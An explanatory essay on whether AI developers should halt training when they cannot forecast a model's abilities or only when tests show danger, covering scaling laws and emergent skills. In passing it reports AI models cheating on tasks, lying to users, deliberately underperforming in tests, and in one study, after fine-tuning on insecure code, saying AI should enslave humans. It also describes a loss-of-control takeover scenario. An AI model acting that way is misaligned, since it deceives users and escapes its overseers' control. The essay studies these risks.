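# Unpredictability and evidence of danger as grounds for stopping AI training

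## Two rules for stopping an AI training run

Companies that build large AI models cannot fully predict what a new model will be able to do before they train it. Some people who worry about this think a developer should not train a model whose abilities it cannot foresee. Others think this ignorance alone justifies little, and that a developer should stop once something specific, such as a test result or an accident, points to danger. Both groups fear a catastrophe, meaning irreversible harm on the scale of a civilisation, up to human extinction. They disagree about how much a developer has to know before that prospect obliges it to stop.

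### How a model comes by its abilities

A training run is the computation that turns data into a working model. The model is a network of simple processing units, and the strengths of the connections between them, called weights, determine what it does. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science with more than 100 expert contributors, estimates that this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The next stage, post-training, includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the algorithm strengthens whatever earned a reward. The reward may come from a person's preference between answers or from an automatic check that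 a piece of maths or code is correct.

The developer of a language model chooses the data, the size of the network and the measure of success, and the optimisation produces whatever internal features reduce the error. Nobody specifies the resulting abilities in the way an engineer decides that a pocket calculator will multiply and supplies the steps. If a network that encodes some chemistry predicts chemistry textbooks better than one that does not, training will tend to produce a network that encodes chemistry, even if the developer only wanted a writing assistant. A capability, in this sense, is anything a model can do when somebody uses or prompts it well, whether or not the developer intended it. Some capabilities are emergent, meaning that larger models have them and the trends from smaller models did not predict them.

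Developers find out what a model can do by testing it. In a capability evaluation, testers try to get the model to do something dangerous, usually piece by piece. Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, described how they might test whether a model could copy itself and acquire resources in Marketplace's *You realized the AI you're creating may be dangerous. Now what?* (2023). They would give it smaller tasks, such as creating a bitcoin wallet or solving a Captcha (the puzzle websites use to screen out bots). If the model succeeds at a task, it has that ability, but a failure shows only that these testers did not bring the ability out with the prompts and tools they used. A model can also become more capable after pretraining. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that gains now come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the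 time of use.

### What the rules say

The unpredictability rule requires a developer to stop training whenever it cannot forecast, within stated bounds, what the next model will be able to do. The evidence rule requires a developer to stop only when an observation gives specific reason to expect serious harm.

The first rule is to stop training whenever a forecast fails, and the second is to stop only when danger has been observed. They conflict only when the forecast has failed but nothing observed so far points to harm.

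The unpredictability rule also misses dangers that a developer can predict. Suppose a developer can confidently forecast that its next model will be able to talk a novice through making a pathogen. Taken literally, the rule does not forbid the run, because the developer knows what to expect. No sensible defender of the rule would accept that, so defenders also need a second rule about known dangers. The dispute is whether ignorance of what a model will be able to do is also a ground for stopping.

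The rule's effect depends on how the "stated bounds" are set. A developer might, for example, forecast with 95 per cent confidence that the next model will complete no more than a fifth of the tasks in a test of laboratory virology. If developers may set bounds as wide as they like, every forecast succeeds and the rule never stops a training run. Requiring bounds to cover every task anyone could ever set would make every forecast fail, so the rule would forbid all new models. A usable version needs a list of the abilities that matter and a tolerable error for each. But the list will omit any ability nobody thought of, and such abilities were much of the original worry.

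Both rules are precautionary principles, a kind of rule that philosophers and lawyers have debated for decades. Under such a principle, a threat of serious harm can justify protective action before anyone has proven the harm. In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson claimed that every version has the same three parts, and *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) builds on his analysis. The damage condition specifies the harm. The knowledge condition specifies how much anyone must know about the link between the activity and that harm. The remedy is the response required if both conditions hold, which can be anything from a ban to more research.

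In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Steel calls the damage condition, the knowledge condition and the remedy a "tripod" and treats each as adjustable. One of his sample versions bans an activity if it might possibly lead to irreversible harm. Another requires some scientific evidence of irreversible harm, and its remedy is only to use a substitute where one is feasible. These versions differ in both the evidence they require and the remedy. The two AI rules can be easier to compare, because they can share a damage condition (catastrophe) and a remedy (a halt) and differ only in the knowledge condition.

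The unpredictability rule fits this frame a little awkwardly, though. Carter and Peterson argue in *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle* that evidence gives grounds for acting against an activity only if it supports a connection between that activity and the damage. "We cannot forecast what this model will be able to do" is not a claim about damage, so a defender of the rule has to add the premise that the abilities the model might turn out to have include some that could cause a catastrophe. The strength of the rule depends on how well that premise is supported.

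Carter and Peterson also distinguish the quality of the evidence from the probability of harm it supports. Someone might know for certain that one activity poses a small risk to a salmon species, and suspect on weak evidence that another poses a large one. AI developers face the same situation when a careful test suggests a small chance of misuse and a loose theoretical argument suggests a large chance of losing control.

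### Five grades of evidence

Carter and Peterson list Manson's sample knowledge conditions as "possible", "suspected" and "reasonable to think". For AI training, it helps to use a finer scale that runs from the weakest grounds to the strongest.

1. Somebody can conceive of the outcome. A model ten times the size of any predecessor might have an ability that nobody has named, and that ability might end in catastrophe. Nobody can say how, and nobody can show that it is impossible.
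2. Somebody can describe a plausible mechanism. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) cites researchers who showed in 2022 that a model meant to generate therapeutic drugs could generate novel biochemical weapons instead. For a new model that nobody has tested, this describes a route to harm and leaves open whether the model can take it.
3. Tests cannot rule the danger out. In 2025 several developers could not exclude that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.
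4. Tests measure a dangerous ability. In one competition that the same survey describes, an AI agent identified 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software, which is useful to the owner of the software and to a burglar.
5. Harm or a near miss has occurred. Security analyses by AI companies indicate that malicious actors and state-associated groups already use AI tools in their cyber operations.

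The scale grades the grounds for expecting a harm, not the harm's size. The cyberattacks in the last item happened, but they were far from catastrophic. For a catastrophe, the top grade can only consist of near misses and smaller harms of the same kind, because stopping training after the catastrophe would be too late.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, the philosopher David Resnik restricts precaution to plausible threats. For him, a conceivable threat is plausible only if scientific arguments support it, such as analogy, precedent or coherence with what else is known. A person can consider a threat plausible and still think it almost certain not to happen.

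The unpredictability rule sets the lowest threshold for stopping: catastrophe need only be conceivable, and it remains conceivable whenever a developer cannot bound what a model will be able to do. Manson called the general form of this view the "catastrophe principle" and rejected it because it is always just as conceivable that the precaution will lead to catastrophe. A defender can raise the threshold one step and demand a halt only when the forecast fails and somebody can also describe a route to disaster. That version is easier to defend, but it gives up the claim that not knowing what a model will be able to do is sufficient reason to stop.

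The evidence rule draws its line at a measured ability or an actual incident. Whether it also covers tests that cannot rule a danger out depends on the tests. The rule asks for a warning sign, an observation that is more likely if the model is dangerous than if it is safe:

P(observation | dangerous) / P(observation | safe) > 1

An inconclusive test result is evidence of danger only if dangerous models are more likely than safe ones to produce it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 per cent of dangerous models and 20 per cent of safe ones would produce it. The ratio is four, so a developer who began with a 1 per cent suspicion of danger should now be at about 4 per cent. If the test is so blunt that 80 per cent of both kinds would produce it, the ratio is one and the suspicion should stay at 1 per cent. Some developers nonetheless treat a danger threshold as crossed unless their tests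 show that it was not. This "cannot rule out" standard combines parts of both rules, because developers who use it act on ignorance, but only about a named danger that somebody has tried to measure.

Raising or lowering the amount of evidence required to stop a training run creates problems. Turner and Hartzell point out that the more evidence a precautionary principle demands, the less it applies under scientific uncertainty, which is the situation it was written for. But it isn't obvious how far to lower the requirement. Carter and Peterson discuss the natural idea that the graver the damage, the less certain anyone needs to be before acting. They note that people with different interests will rate the same damage differently, so somebody must decide whose rating sets the standard. That problem is smaller for human extinction than for the loss of a salmon species.

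### Not starting, pausing and abandoning

A halt is only one kind of precaution. Turner and Hartzell distinguish between abstaining from a risky activity, making the harm less likely, reducing the damage, and repairing it afterwards. The developers who could not rule out in 2025 that their models could help with biological weapons released them with additional safeguards rather than abstaining.

A developer can halt training by declining to start a run, pausing one that is under way, or abandoning it for good. The unpredictability rule applies most naturally before a run starts, since it requires a forecast of a model that does not yet exist. The evidence rule is hard to apply that early, because only the model's predecessors are available for testing. It applies more readily during a run, especially in post-training, where developers already alternate between training and testing. Neither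 rule directly requires a developer to abandon a run, but a pause becomes abandonment when nobody can meet the condition for resuming.

The two rules set different conditions for resuming work. Under the unpredictability rule, the developer needs a forecast that falls within the bounds. The forecast has to come from smaller models or a better theory of training, since the developer cannot finish the run to see the result. If neither produces one, the pause continues indefinitely. Under the evidence rule, the developer has to work out what caused the observation that led to the halt and show that the danger is absent or under control. It can study the half-trained model, which helps, but the pause may still be long, because a developer that has measured an ability to design weapons may find no reliable way to remove it.

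### The open letter and "coordinated pausing"

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. The letter objected to systems that not even their creators could "understand, predict, or reliably control", and called for a step back from "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities". This comes close to the unpredictability rule, and the pause was meant for every lab training systems more powerful than GPT-4, whatever the lab's tests had found.

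The Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a six-month pause appealed to research on the risks of AI as well as to unpredictability. The institute's answers to questions also cited the drug-design model and an episode in which testers prompted GPT-4 into tricking a human worker into solving a Captcha. The six-month limit fit neither rule, since waiting six months would not by itself make systems predictable. The letter also called for labs and independent experts to use the time to write shared protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", a more demanding condition than a forecast. The institute conceded within days that the governance work would take longer than six months. Its 2025 Statement on Superintelligence set no date. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence that would lift only once scientists broadly agreed that the work would be safe and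 controllable, and the public strongly backed it.

The 2023 pause did not happen. That autumn Jide Alaga and Schuett proposed an alternative called "coordinated pausing", which Schuett explained to Marketplace. Developers would run specific tests for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop and hold back the release until it understood the problem, had made the model safe and could show that it was safe. The other frontier developers would pause too, because their models might well have similar capabilities. The length of a pause would depend on the problem, and there could be many pauses as more dangerous systems were found.

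Under both proposals, every leading developer would halt together, and governments might have to enforce the halt. The proposals differ on what should trigger it. Schuett described himself and his co-author as "highly uncertain" about how dangerous the next models would be, and concluded that developers should test and collect evidence so that they could act if the danger turned out to be real. In Manson's terms, uncertainty still calls for a remedy on this view, but the remedy is testing, and developers would halt only after a bad result.

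Schuett's scheme depends heavily on the tests, which he named as its main obstacle. Good evaluations did not exist for every dangerous capability, only a few dozen people could carry them out, and the existing ones might not be good enough. Antitrust law was another obstacle, since an agreement among competitors to stop work together is probably illegal. To get around this, the developers could hire the same outside auditor and write the duty to pause into their contracts with it.

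## How far a new model's abilities can be forecast

Before training a model, a developer can often forecast its average prediction error to within a few per cent, but has almost no way to forecast what people will do with the model. The unpredictability rule would therefore stop few training runs if developers had to forecast only the error, but nearly all if they had to forecast the consequences. The evidence rule also depends on forecasting, because a dangerous ability that appears unexpectedly may leave no time to act on evidence of it.

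### Average error and test scores

In pretraining, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The loss measures its average error: the lower the probability it gave to the tokens that actually came next, the higher the loss. Developers forecast the loss with a scaling law, a formula that they fit to small, cheap training runs and extend to an expensive one. The most widely used version comes from a 2022 study that produced a model called Chinchilla:

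L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of weights (parameters) in the network, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large network and unlimited data, because text is never perfectly predictable. A and B set how much extra loss comes from having too small a network and too little data. The exponents α and β set how quickly each part of that extra loss shrinks as N and D grow. The developer measures L in many small runs, fits the five constants to the results, and then puts in the N and D of the planned model to forecast its loss.

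A language model's loss falls predictably but slowly with scale. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) found that doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5 per cent. In *Skaling* (2026), Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues tested how well such formulas predict the loss of larger models. They fitted the Chinchilla formula to 302 runs and used it to predict seven bigger ones, with up to 25 billion parameters, with an average error of 2.5 per cent. On a second set of runs the error was 5.2 per cent. The formula adds a term that shrinks as the network grows to one that shrinks as the data grows. They reduced the error to 0.7 per cent by raising this sum to a fitted power, which lets network size and data interact.

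These forecasts become less accurate the further they extrapolate beyond the test runs. If a developer's estimate of the exponent is off by 0.01, the forecast of the loss above the floor will be about 2 per cent wrong at ten times the computing power (compute) of the largest test run, and about 7 per cent wrong at a thousand times. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) adds that a change in the training data or the optimisation method can alter the curve itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats a scaling law as a local empirical model, not a universal theorem. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) is fairly optimistic. It finds that the laws hold even for networks of a few million parameters if researchers tune the networks rigorously, but it also urges care in extrapolating.

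Even a perfect forecast of a model's loss would not be enough to predict most of its abilities, because the loss is an average over an enormous amount of text. Suppose, for illustration, that a skill affects one token in a million and that acquiring it lowers the loss on those tokens by 5. The average loss then falls by 0.000005. If the total loss is about 2, a forecast accurate to half a per cent can be off by 0.01, or 2,000 times the effect of the skill.

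Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, come closer to what people want to know. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models at Apple with up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on twelve benchmarks. They used a formula much like the one for loss:

−log Q = A/C^α

Q is the share of correct answers, rescaled for multiple-choice tests so that guessing scores zero. C is the compute used in training, and A and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. The researchers fitted the formula to smaller runs and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute. The average error was 2 percentage points, and the largest error, on a set of school maths problems, was 5.6 points. Krajewski and colleagues recount that OpenAI had earlier extrapolated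 further for GPT-4, forecasting its average pass rate on a set of programming exercises from models trained with as little as a thousandth of the compute. Results on individual exercises, however, did not always improve with scale.

The Apple forecasts depended on a fixed recipe, with the same data mixture and the same ratio of data to parameters throughout. The researchers also left out of the fit any run that scored within five points of guessing, because such results were too noisy. This is a serious limit when forecasting dangerous abilities, because small models that cannot yet do a task all score near zero and leave no trend to extend. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) gives this as a reason why particular abilities are harder to forecast than loss. Post-training can also shift scores substantially without any more pretraining compute, so models with similar compute vary widely, according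 to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026).

### How a smooth trend can hide a jump

Suppose a task takes 20 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time will complete the whole task about 12 per cent of the time, because 0.9 to the power of 20 is about 0.12. At 95 per cent per step the completion rate is 36 per cent, and at 99 per cent it is 82 per cent. A developer who tracks single steps would see a steady improvement of nine points while the model went from usually failing the whole task to usually completing it.

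In this example the developer could forecast the jump by measuring the success rate on single steps and multiplying. But a small error in the per-step rate becomes a large error in the forecast for the whole task. If the developer estimates 95 per cent per step and the true rate could be anywhere from 93 to 97, success on the whole task could be anywhere from 23 to 54 per cent. Multiplying is also less accurate for real tasks, because a model may notice a mistake and fix it, or one early mistake may make others more likely. And the developer can measure a task's steps only if it has thought of the task.

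Ganguli and colleagues, among others, described this mixture of smooth averages and abrupt skills in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). Wei and colleagues coined the term "emergent abilities" the same year, and many people took such abilities as evidence against forecasting, according to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026). Some researchers have since argued that the jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring and that finer measures rise smoothly. Others have found jumps on continuous measures too, according to Kendiukhov's *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025).

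### When a skill will appear

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried to predict when one skill, induction, would appear during training. A model with this skill that has seen "A B" earlier in a text predicts B when A comes up again. Transformers are the type of network behind today's language models, and small ones acquire induction abruptly. A simpler component that links each token to the one before it forms first, and Howe used it as a warning that induction was coming.

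Working alone with one consumer graphics card, Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language. The runs differed only in their random seed, and the skill appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Howe also trained 15 models that could not acquire the skill, ten because their data contained no repetition and five because they had only one layer. The alarm went off before the skill appeared in all 30 models that acquired it, and never went off in the other 15. The median warning was 975 steps, or about 15 per cent of training. An alarm based on the loss ranked the runs just as well, but typically gave only 50 steps of warning.

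Howe then used half of the 30 runs to set a forecast interval 300 steps wide, meant to contain the true time in 90 per cent of cases. It did so in all of the other 15. Howe fixed the rule in advance and tried it on new models, where it was right in all ten runs with a wider network and in nine of ten with a different artificial language. But halving the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the weights, more than doubled the gap between the alarm and the skill's appearance, so a fixed gap could not be right in general. Howe replaced it with a proportional rule, which puts the skill's appearance at about 1.19 times the step count at which the alarm went off. The interval for this rule was right in all five runs at another new learning rate.

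The alarm failed in a language that Howe designed to defeat it. The precursor was useful for another purpose in that language, so it formed in all ten models that could not acquire induction and set off a false alarm in each. Howe eliminated these false alarms by requiring an early change in the model's behaviour as well as the precursor.

These are good results for one skill in very small models, but Howe lists applicability to frontier models as "not established". Induction has a known precursor, which most worrying capabilities lack. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that methods for understanding models' inner workings have lagged behind the models' abilities. Companies also train one large model at a time, so they have no set of identical runs for calibrating an alarm and no runs with the capability deliberately blocked for counting false alarms.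 Even if the method carried over, the warning would come during training, so a developer could use it to decide when to pause a run but not whether to start one.

### What a model tends to do

A model may be able to do something dangerous but almost never do it. Developers usually test for such behaviour with hundreds or thousands of queries, but a model in public use may process billions a day, so a response too rare to appear in testing can still appear in use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to estimate this risk from a small test.

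For each query, the researchers estimated p, the probability that the model would produce the unwanted output. Even a query that the model nearly always refuses may have a p slightly above zero. They then converted the ten highest values in the test to the scale −log(−log p). On that scale, the highest value rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries, so they could extend the line to a much larger number of queries.

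They tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes and models they tried, 72 per cent of the forecasts for the single worst query were that close, and 34 per cent were too low. They also gave a model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, under many different standing instructions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average. They note that a model's answers to such questions may not match its behaviour in more open-ended situations.

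A factor of ten in either direction is a wide margin, since a forecast of one in 10,000 could mean anything from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000. It is still far better than concluding that there is no risk because a test found no problems. But Jones and colleagues assumed that queries in use would resemble those in the test, which can fail because attackers change their methods. They also extrapolated by a factor of at most a thousand. Their method needs a trained model to query, so it cannot forecast a model's tendencies before training.

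### Effects in the world and the record of human forecasts

The effects of a new ability depend on who uses it, how much it costs them, and how other people respond. No scaling law covers these effects, so people forecast them by judgement. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that respondents to a survey of predictions for 2025 were, as a group, about right on benchmarks, but underestimated how fast AI companies' revenue would grow and overestimated how prominent AI would become as a public issue.

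An earlier group of forecasters did worse on benchmarks. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to predict long-term risks and many nearer events. Some were experts in the subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate predictions. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The institute's report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, found the two groups about equally accurate overall. But the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* explains that both groups underestimated AI's progress on three benchmarks, covering competition maths, general knowledge and the reading of long texts, and that the superforecasters underestimated it more.

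Experts and superforecasters on later panels raised their estimates of AI's impact between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Forecasters still disagree. In another round, described in the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median forecast for AI's performance on a set of hard programming problems was low, but a quarter of the superforecasters expected AI to solve at least 60 per cent of them by 2030. A consistent underestimate is less of a problem than a random error because forecasters can correct for it, and the predictions for 2025 suggest that some may have done so.

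Forecasts that extend a measured trend can also be wrong. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures the length of cybersecurity tasks by the time a human expert would need, and estimates the longest tasks that models can complete with an 80 per cent success rate. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, which is nearly threefold growth in a year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, which is nearly sixfold growth in a year. Two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends.

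AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) describes its fitted curve as "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law". The test suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the newest models complete nearly all of them, so the suite can barely measure those models' abilities. AISI also received a later version of Mythos Preview that completed a simulated network attack no model had completed before, so a forecast about a model can become outdated even while the model keeps the same name. The results also do not show how well any of these models would attack defended real-world systems, which is the harm a forecast would most need to cover.

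### Which way the surprises have gone

Many surprises have been useful. Larger models turned out to be capable of multi-step arithmetic and of picking up a new pattern from examples in the prompt, and AI improved at maths faster than the forecasters of 2022 expected. Other surprises have been neither clearly useful nor clearly harmful. For example, Howe noticed that one small public model lost much of its skill at induction late in training.

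The clearest harmful surprise concerns a tendency rather than an ability. Betley and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), gave GPT-4o further training on about 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The resulting model answered some questions unrelated to code by giving malicious advice or saying that AI should enslave humans, about 20 per cent of the time on a selected set. The effect did not appear when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. A developer who looked only at the loss or the benchmarks would have had little reason to expect the harmful answers. Incidents in which AI agents have attacked systems outside their tests are also harmful surprises.

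The improvement in cybersecurity fits in both groups. AISI says defenders have used recent models to make significant advances in finding vulnerabilities, and an attacker can use the same ability.

Counting reported surprises cannot settle whether unforeseen benefits offset unforeseen harms. Companies advertise useful surprises and safety researchers look for harmful ones, but hardly anybody writes up a surprise that makes no difference. A developer may also find and correct a harmful tendency before release without publishing anything. A count gives a new skill at arithmetic the same weight as a new skill at breaking into computers, regardless of their consequences. Past models were also too weak to do the worst things people fear, and nobody would be left to record a surprise that killed everyone.

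### How accurate a forecast has to be

Unpredictability comes in degrees, so the unpredictability rule has to set a limit on forecast error for each ability, and that limit can decide whether a run goes ahead. Krajewski and colleagues' forecasts would pass on eleven of their twelve benchmarks if the rule allowed an average error of 3 percentage points on each, but on only two if it allowed 1 point.

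The accuracy of a forecast also depends heavily on which abilities the rule lists and how far beyond earlier models the forecast must reach. A developer that plans to use five times the compute of its earlier runs, with the same recipe, might well forecast the new model's score on a reading test to within 3 points. But none of these methods would let it forecast, before training starts, when the model will become able to plan a cyberattack.

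## The argument that not knowing is enough

A developer that cannot forecast when its next model will become able to plan a cyberattack can decline to train it. The strongest case for saying that it must decline has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The developer cannot bound what the training run will produce.
2. A model that causes a catastrophe lies within the unbounded range.
3. The people who would suffer the catastrophe have not consented to the risk.
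4. Training the model and using it inside the company already expose them to the risk, before any release.
5. So the developer must stop until it can set a bound.

The four listed premises describe a situation, but the conclusion is about what the developer ought to do. The argument therefore also needs a moral premise that nobody may expose other people to a possible catastrophe without first showing that the danger is within bounds. This premise puts the burden of proof on the developer, and someone who accepts the other four might still reject it.

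### Unpredictable and unbounded

Nobody can predict which six balls a lottery machine will draw, but that is no reason to switch it off. Every possible result is a set of six numbers, and the organisers know the largest prize they might have to pay and can insure against it. A supporter of the unpredictability rule therefore has to show that a training run is unpredictable and that nobody knows a limit to the harm it could cause.

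Some AI models are nearly as well bounded as the lottery machine. A model that sorts photographs of crops into healthy and diseased will make mistakes that its developer cannot foresee, but its output is always one of two labels, and farmers can work out in advance what a wrong label would cost them. A general-purpose language model writes text and code and, as an agent, sends commands to other software, so the form of its output hardly limits its effects.

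The developer of a language model might still set a bound on the harm it could do without forecasting each ability. A model that uses the same methods as models people have used safely for years, but a hundredth of the computing power, is unlikely to be more dangerous than they are. The developer could also contain the model, since a model that cannot reach the internet can do little damage outside the building as long as the barriers hold and nobody acts on its advice. The claim that the developer cannot set a bound is therefore false for most training runs, but it is much more plausible for the largest ones, which go beyond all earlier models and produce systems that developers then connect to tools.

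A bound can also fail when conditions change. Anders Sandberg's blog post *Don't Worry* discusses a 1940 *Scientific American* article that told readers not to fear a nuclear chain reaction. In a French experiment, the neutrons from split uranium atoms moved too fast to split many more atoms, so the reaction died out. The experiment was sound, but engineers later built reactors that slow the neutrons down, and bombs from material that fast neutrons can split. An AI developer makes the same mistake if it tests a model without tools, finds it harmless, and assumes it will still be harmless with tools.

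### Why a bare possibility is not enough

Manson's objection to the catastrophe principle, as Turner and Hartzell explain, resembles an objection to Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that the mere possibility of eternal punishment for unbelief is reason enough to believe in God. Critics replied that, for all anyone knows, God rewards people who follow the evidence and punishes those who believe in order to stay safe. Similarly, if a developer stops a training run, a less careful one might take the lead and cause a catastrophe, so the principle would forbid both training the model and stopping.

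The objection also applies to risks other than AI. Sandberg's example is the risk that somebody will summon an army of demons. Most academics would give this a negligible probability, but many people believe in demons, and a modest academic might move 1 per cent of the way towards their view. The academic would then put the probability at about 1 per cent, which is far too high to ignore when the outcome is the end of the world. The academic would also have to make the same adjustment for every other alarming theory with sincere believers.

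Defenders of precaution usually reply that it applies only to realistic threats. Among writers on the ethics of climate change, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner limits it to "realistic outcomes", and Henry Shue has an "anti-paranoia requirement". Carter and Peterson discuss the de minimis principle, under which people may ignore far-fetched risks.

Nobody has found a good cut-off below which risks can be ignored. Sandberg considers ignoring any risk of human extinction below one in 10 billion, because the expected number of deaths among people now alive would be less than one. But one estimate is that extinction would also prevent 10^46 future lives. If those lives count, the same reasoning gives a cut-off of one in 10^46, and almost no risk would fall below it. He notes that Peterson has argued against any fixed cut-off.

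If the cut-off depends on the severity of the harm, the problem of the demons returns, since the end of the world is as severe as harms get. But if severity makes no difference, Carter and Peterson point out that a defender of precaution cannot explain why irreversible catastrophes deserve special treatment. A reasonable compromise is to require some minimum of evidence for any threat, however terrible, and then let severity reduce the amount of further evidence needed for action. The demon army is ruled out because it lacks that minimum.

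### Whether the known routes to catastrophe are realistic

Misuse of AI passes this test fairly easily. States have made biological weapons without AI, and by 2025 several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices do so. It is less clear that misuse could cause civilisation-scale harm. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) think humanity could probably survive AI-assisted weapons, wars and oppression. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the development of AI much more capable than people.

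They most fear that humans will permanently lose control over AI. Nobody can interpret a model's weights well enough to install a chosen goal. Models are getting better at pursuing goals through long tasks, and some already cheat on tasks and lie to users, although their developers try to prevent it. Several companies intend to build systems that surpass humans at every cognitive task. If such a system had goals that conflicted with human survival, it might be able to disempower humanity permanently.

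The evidence is weaker for the later steps of this route. Researchers have observed the cheating and the lying, and the companies announce their own aims. But nobody has observed an AI that could overpower humanity, and a model that cheats on a programming test may be a poor guide to one. Scher and colleagues say that they offer "general intuitions" about the difficulty of alignment (making a model pursue the goals its developers intend) and do not fully defend their view of it. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at all tasks. The survey is evidence that specialists take the threat seriously, but it does not help explain how an AI would cause such an outcome. The route is realistic in the sense that defenders of precaution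 mean, and its probability remains very uncertain.

Both routes depend on particular abilities, such as designing pathogens, deceiving supervisors or doing AI research without help, so they support a halt when a developer cannot put an upper limit on those abilities. Neither route supports halting the training of a new weather-forecasting model whose developer cannot say exactly how well it will forecast hurricanes.

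A supporter of the unpredictability rule can argue that a system with a large enough general advantage would find some route to disaster, even if nobody could name the route or the abilities involved in advance. A small army facing a much bigger and better-equipped one can expect to lose even if it has no idea where the attack will come. The argument is reasonable when applied to systems far more capable than people. It is less convincing for the next model in a series, because somebody first has to show that the advantage could be that large and that the system might act against people.

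OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) reserves its full procedures for risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself meet these criteria. OpenAI put a model's ability to copy itself, or to underperform deliberately in tests, in a separate category for research. Requiring a risk to be measurable makes sense for a company that needs to run tests, but it excludes dangers that nobody yet knows how to measure, which are the kind the unpredictability rule is meant to address.

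### One run or the whole series

Even if a catastrophe is realistic, any one training run may be very unlikely to cause it. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* that this makes precaution hard to apply. Each slightly more advanced model adds very little risk, so a decision-maker who considers one model at a time will probably go ahead for the sake of the benefits, while one who considers the whole series will probably recommend caution. The precautionary principle does not settle which framing is correct.

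Suppose, with invented numbers, that every new frontier model brings a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe. A developer could truthfully describe each training run as 99.9 per cent safe, but if companies train 200 of these models, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18 per cent.

The unpredictability rule partly avoids this difficulty because a failure to set a bound triggers it, however small the step. But it handles another of Vredenburgh's cases badly. Following the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, she describes risks that build up as AI spreads through banks, governments and armies, making them more fragile until a shock they would once have survived brings them down. She compares this to a financial crisis. No single training run causes such a collapse, and a perfect forecast of each model's abilities would not reveal it, so she recommends monitoring the resilience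 of the whole system.

### Consent and exposure

People routinely impose small risks on one another without asking. Drivers, for example, do not get the consent of every pedestrian. A lack of consent is therefore not enough to forbid a risk. It matters more with AI because the possible harm is extinction, nobody can move out of the way, nobody would be left to compensate, and future generations cannot consent.

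No developer could get eight billion people to agree, so a rule requiring this would forbid every technology with worldwide effects. Governments can accept some risks on behalf of their citizens, as they do when they license a nuclear power station. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI that might cause human extinction, even though scientists disagree about the probability. They base this on the precautionary principle and on states' duty to protect the right to life. Their argument supports regulation, which need not include a halt, and they acknowledge that no legal framework for this threat exists yet.

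If no institution can decide for society, a developer has nobody to ask. OpenAI's November 2026 essay *People must remain in control of the future* accepts that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the essay gives governments no specific role and names nobody to check that companies keep to the limits.

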